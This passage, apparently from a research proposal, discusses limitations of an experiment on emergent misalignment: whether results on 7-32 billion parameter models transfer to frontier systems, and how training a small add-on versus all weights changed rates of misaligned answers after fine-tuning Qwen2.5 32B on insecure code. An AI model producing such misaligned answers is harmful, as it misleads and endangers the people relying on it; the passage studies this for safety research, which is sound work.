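The last difficulty is that the experiment is practical on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which may not behave like frontier systems. For example, harmful answers became easier to separate from general ability as Qwen2.5 models grew. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, so the trend is disputed. Either way, a result at 7 billion parameters is a poor basis for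 a claim about models with 200 billion.

The training method can matter as much. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code. When they trained a small add-on, 3.4 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent when they trained all the weights on the same data. They suggest that the add-on had too little capacity to learn the narrow task by itself and learned a general direction instead. If that also holds for penalties, experiments with add-ons would overstate how much the penalty depends on a concept of harm. The experiment should therefore train all the weights in each of the ten versions, at two or more model sizes. Only the developer of a closed frontier model could repeat the test on it, because the projection needs access to the activations at every training step.
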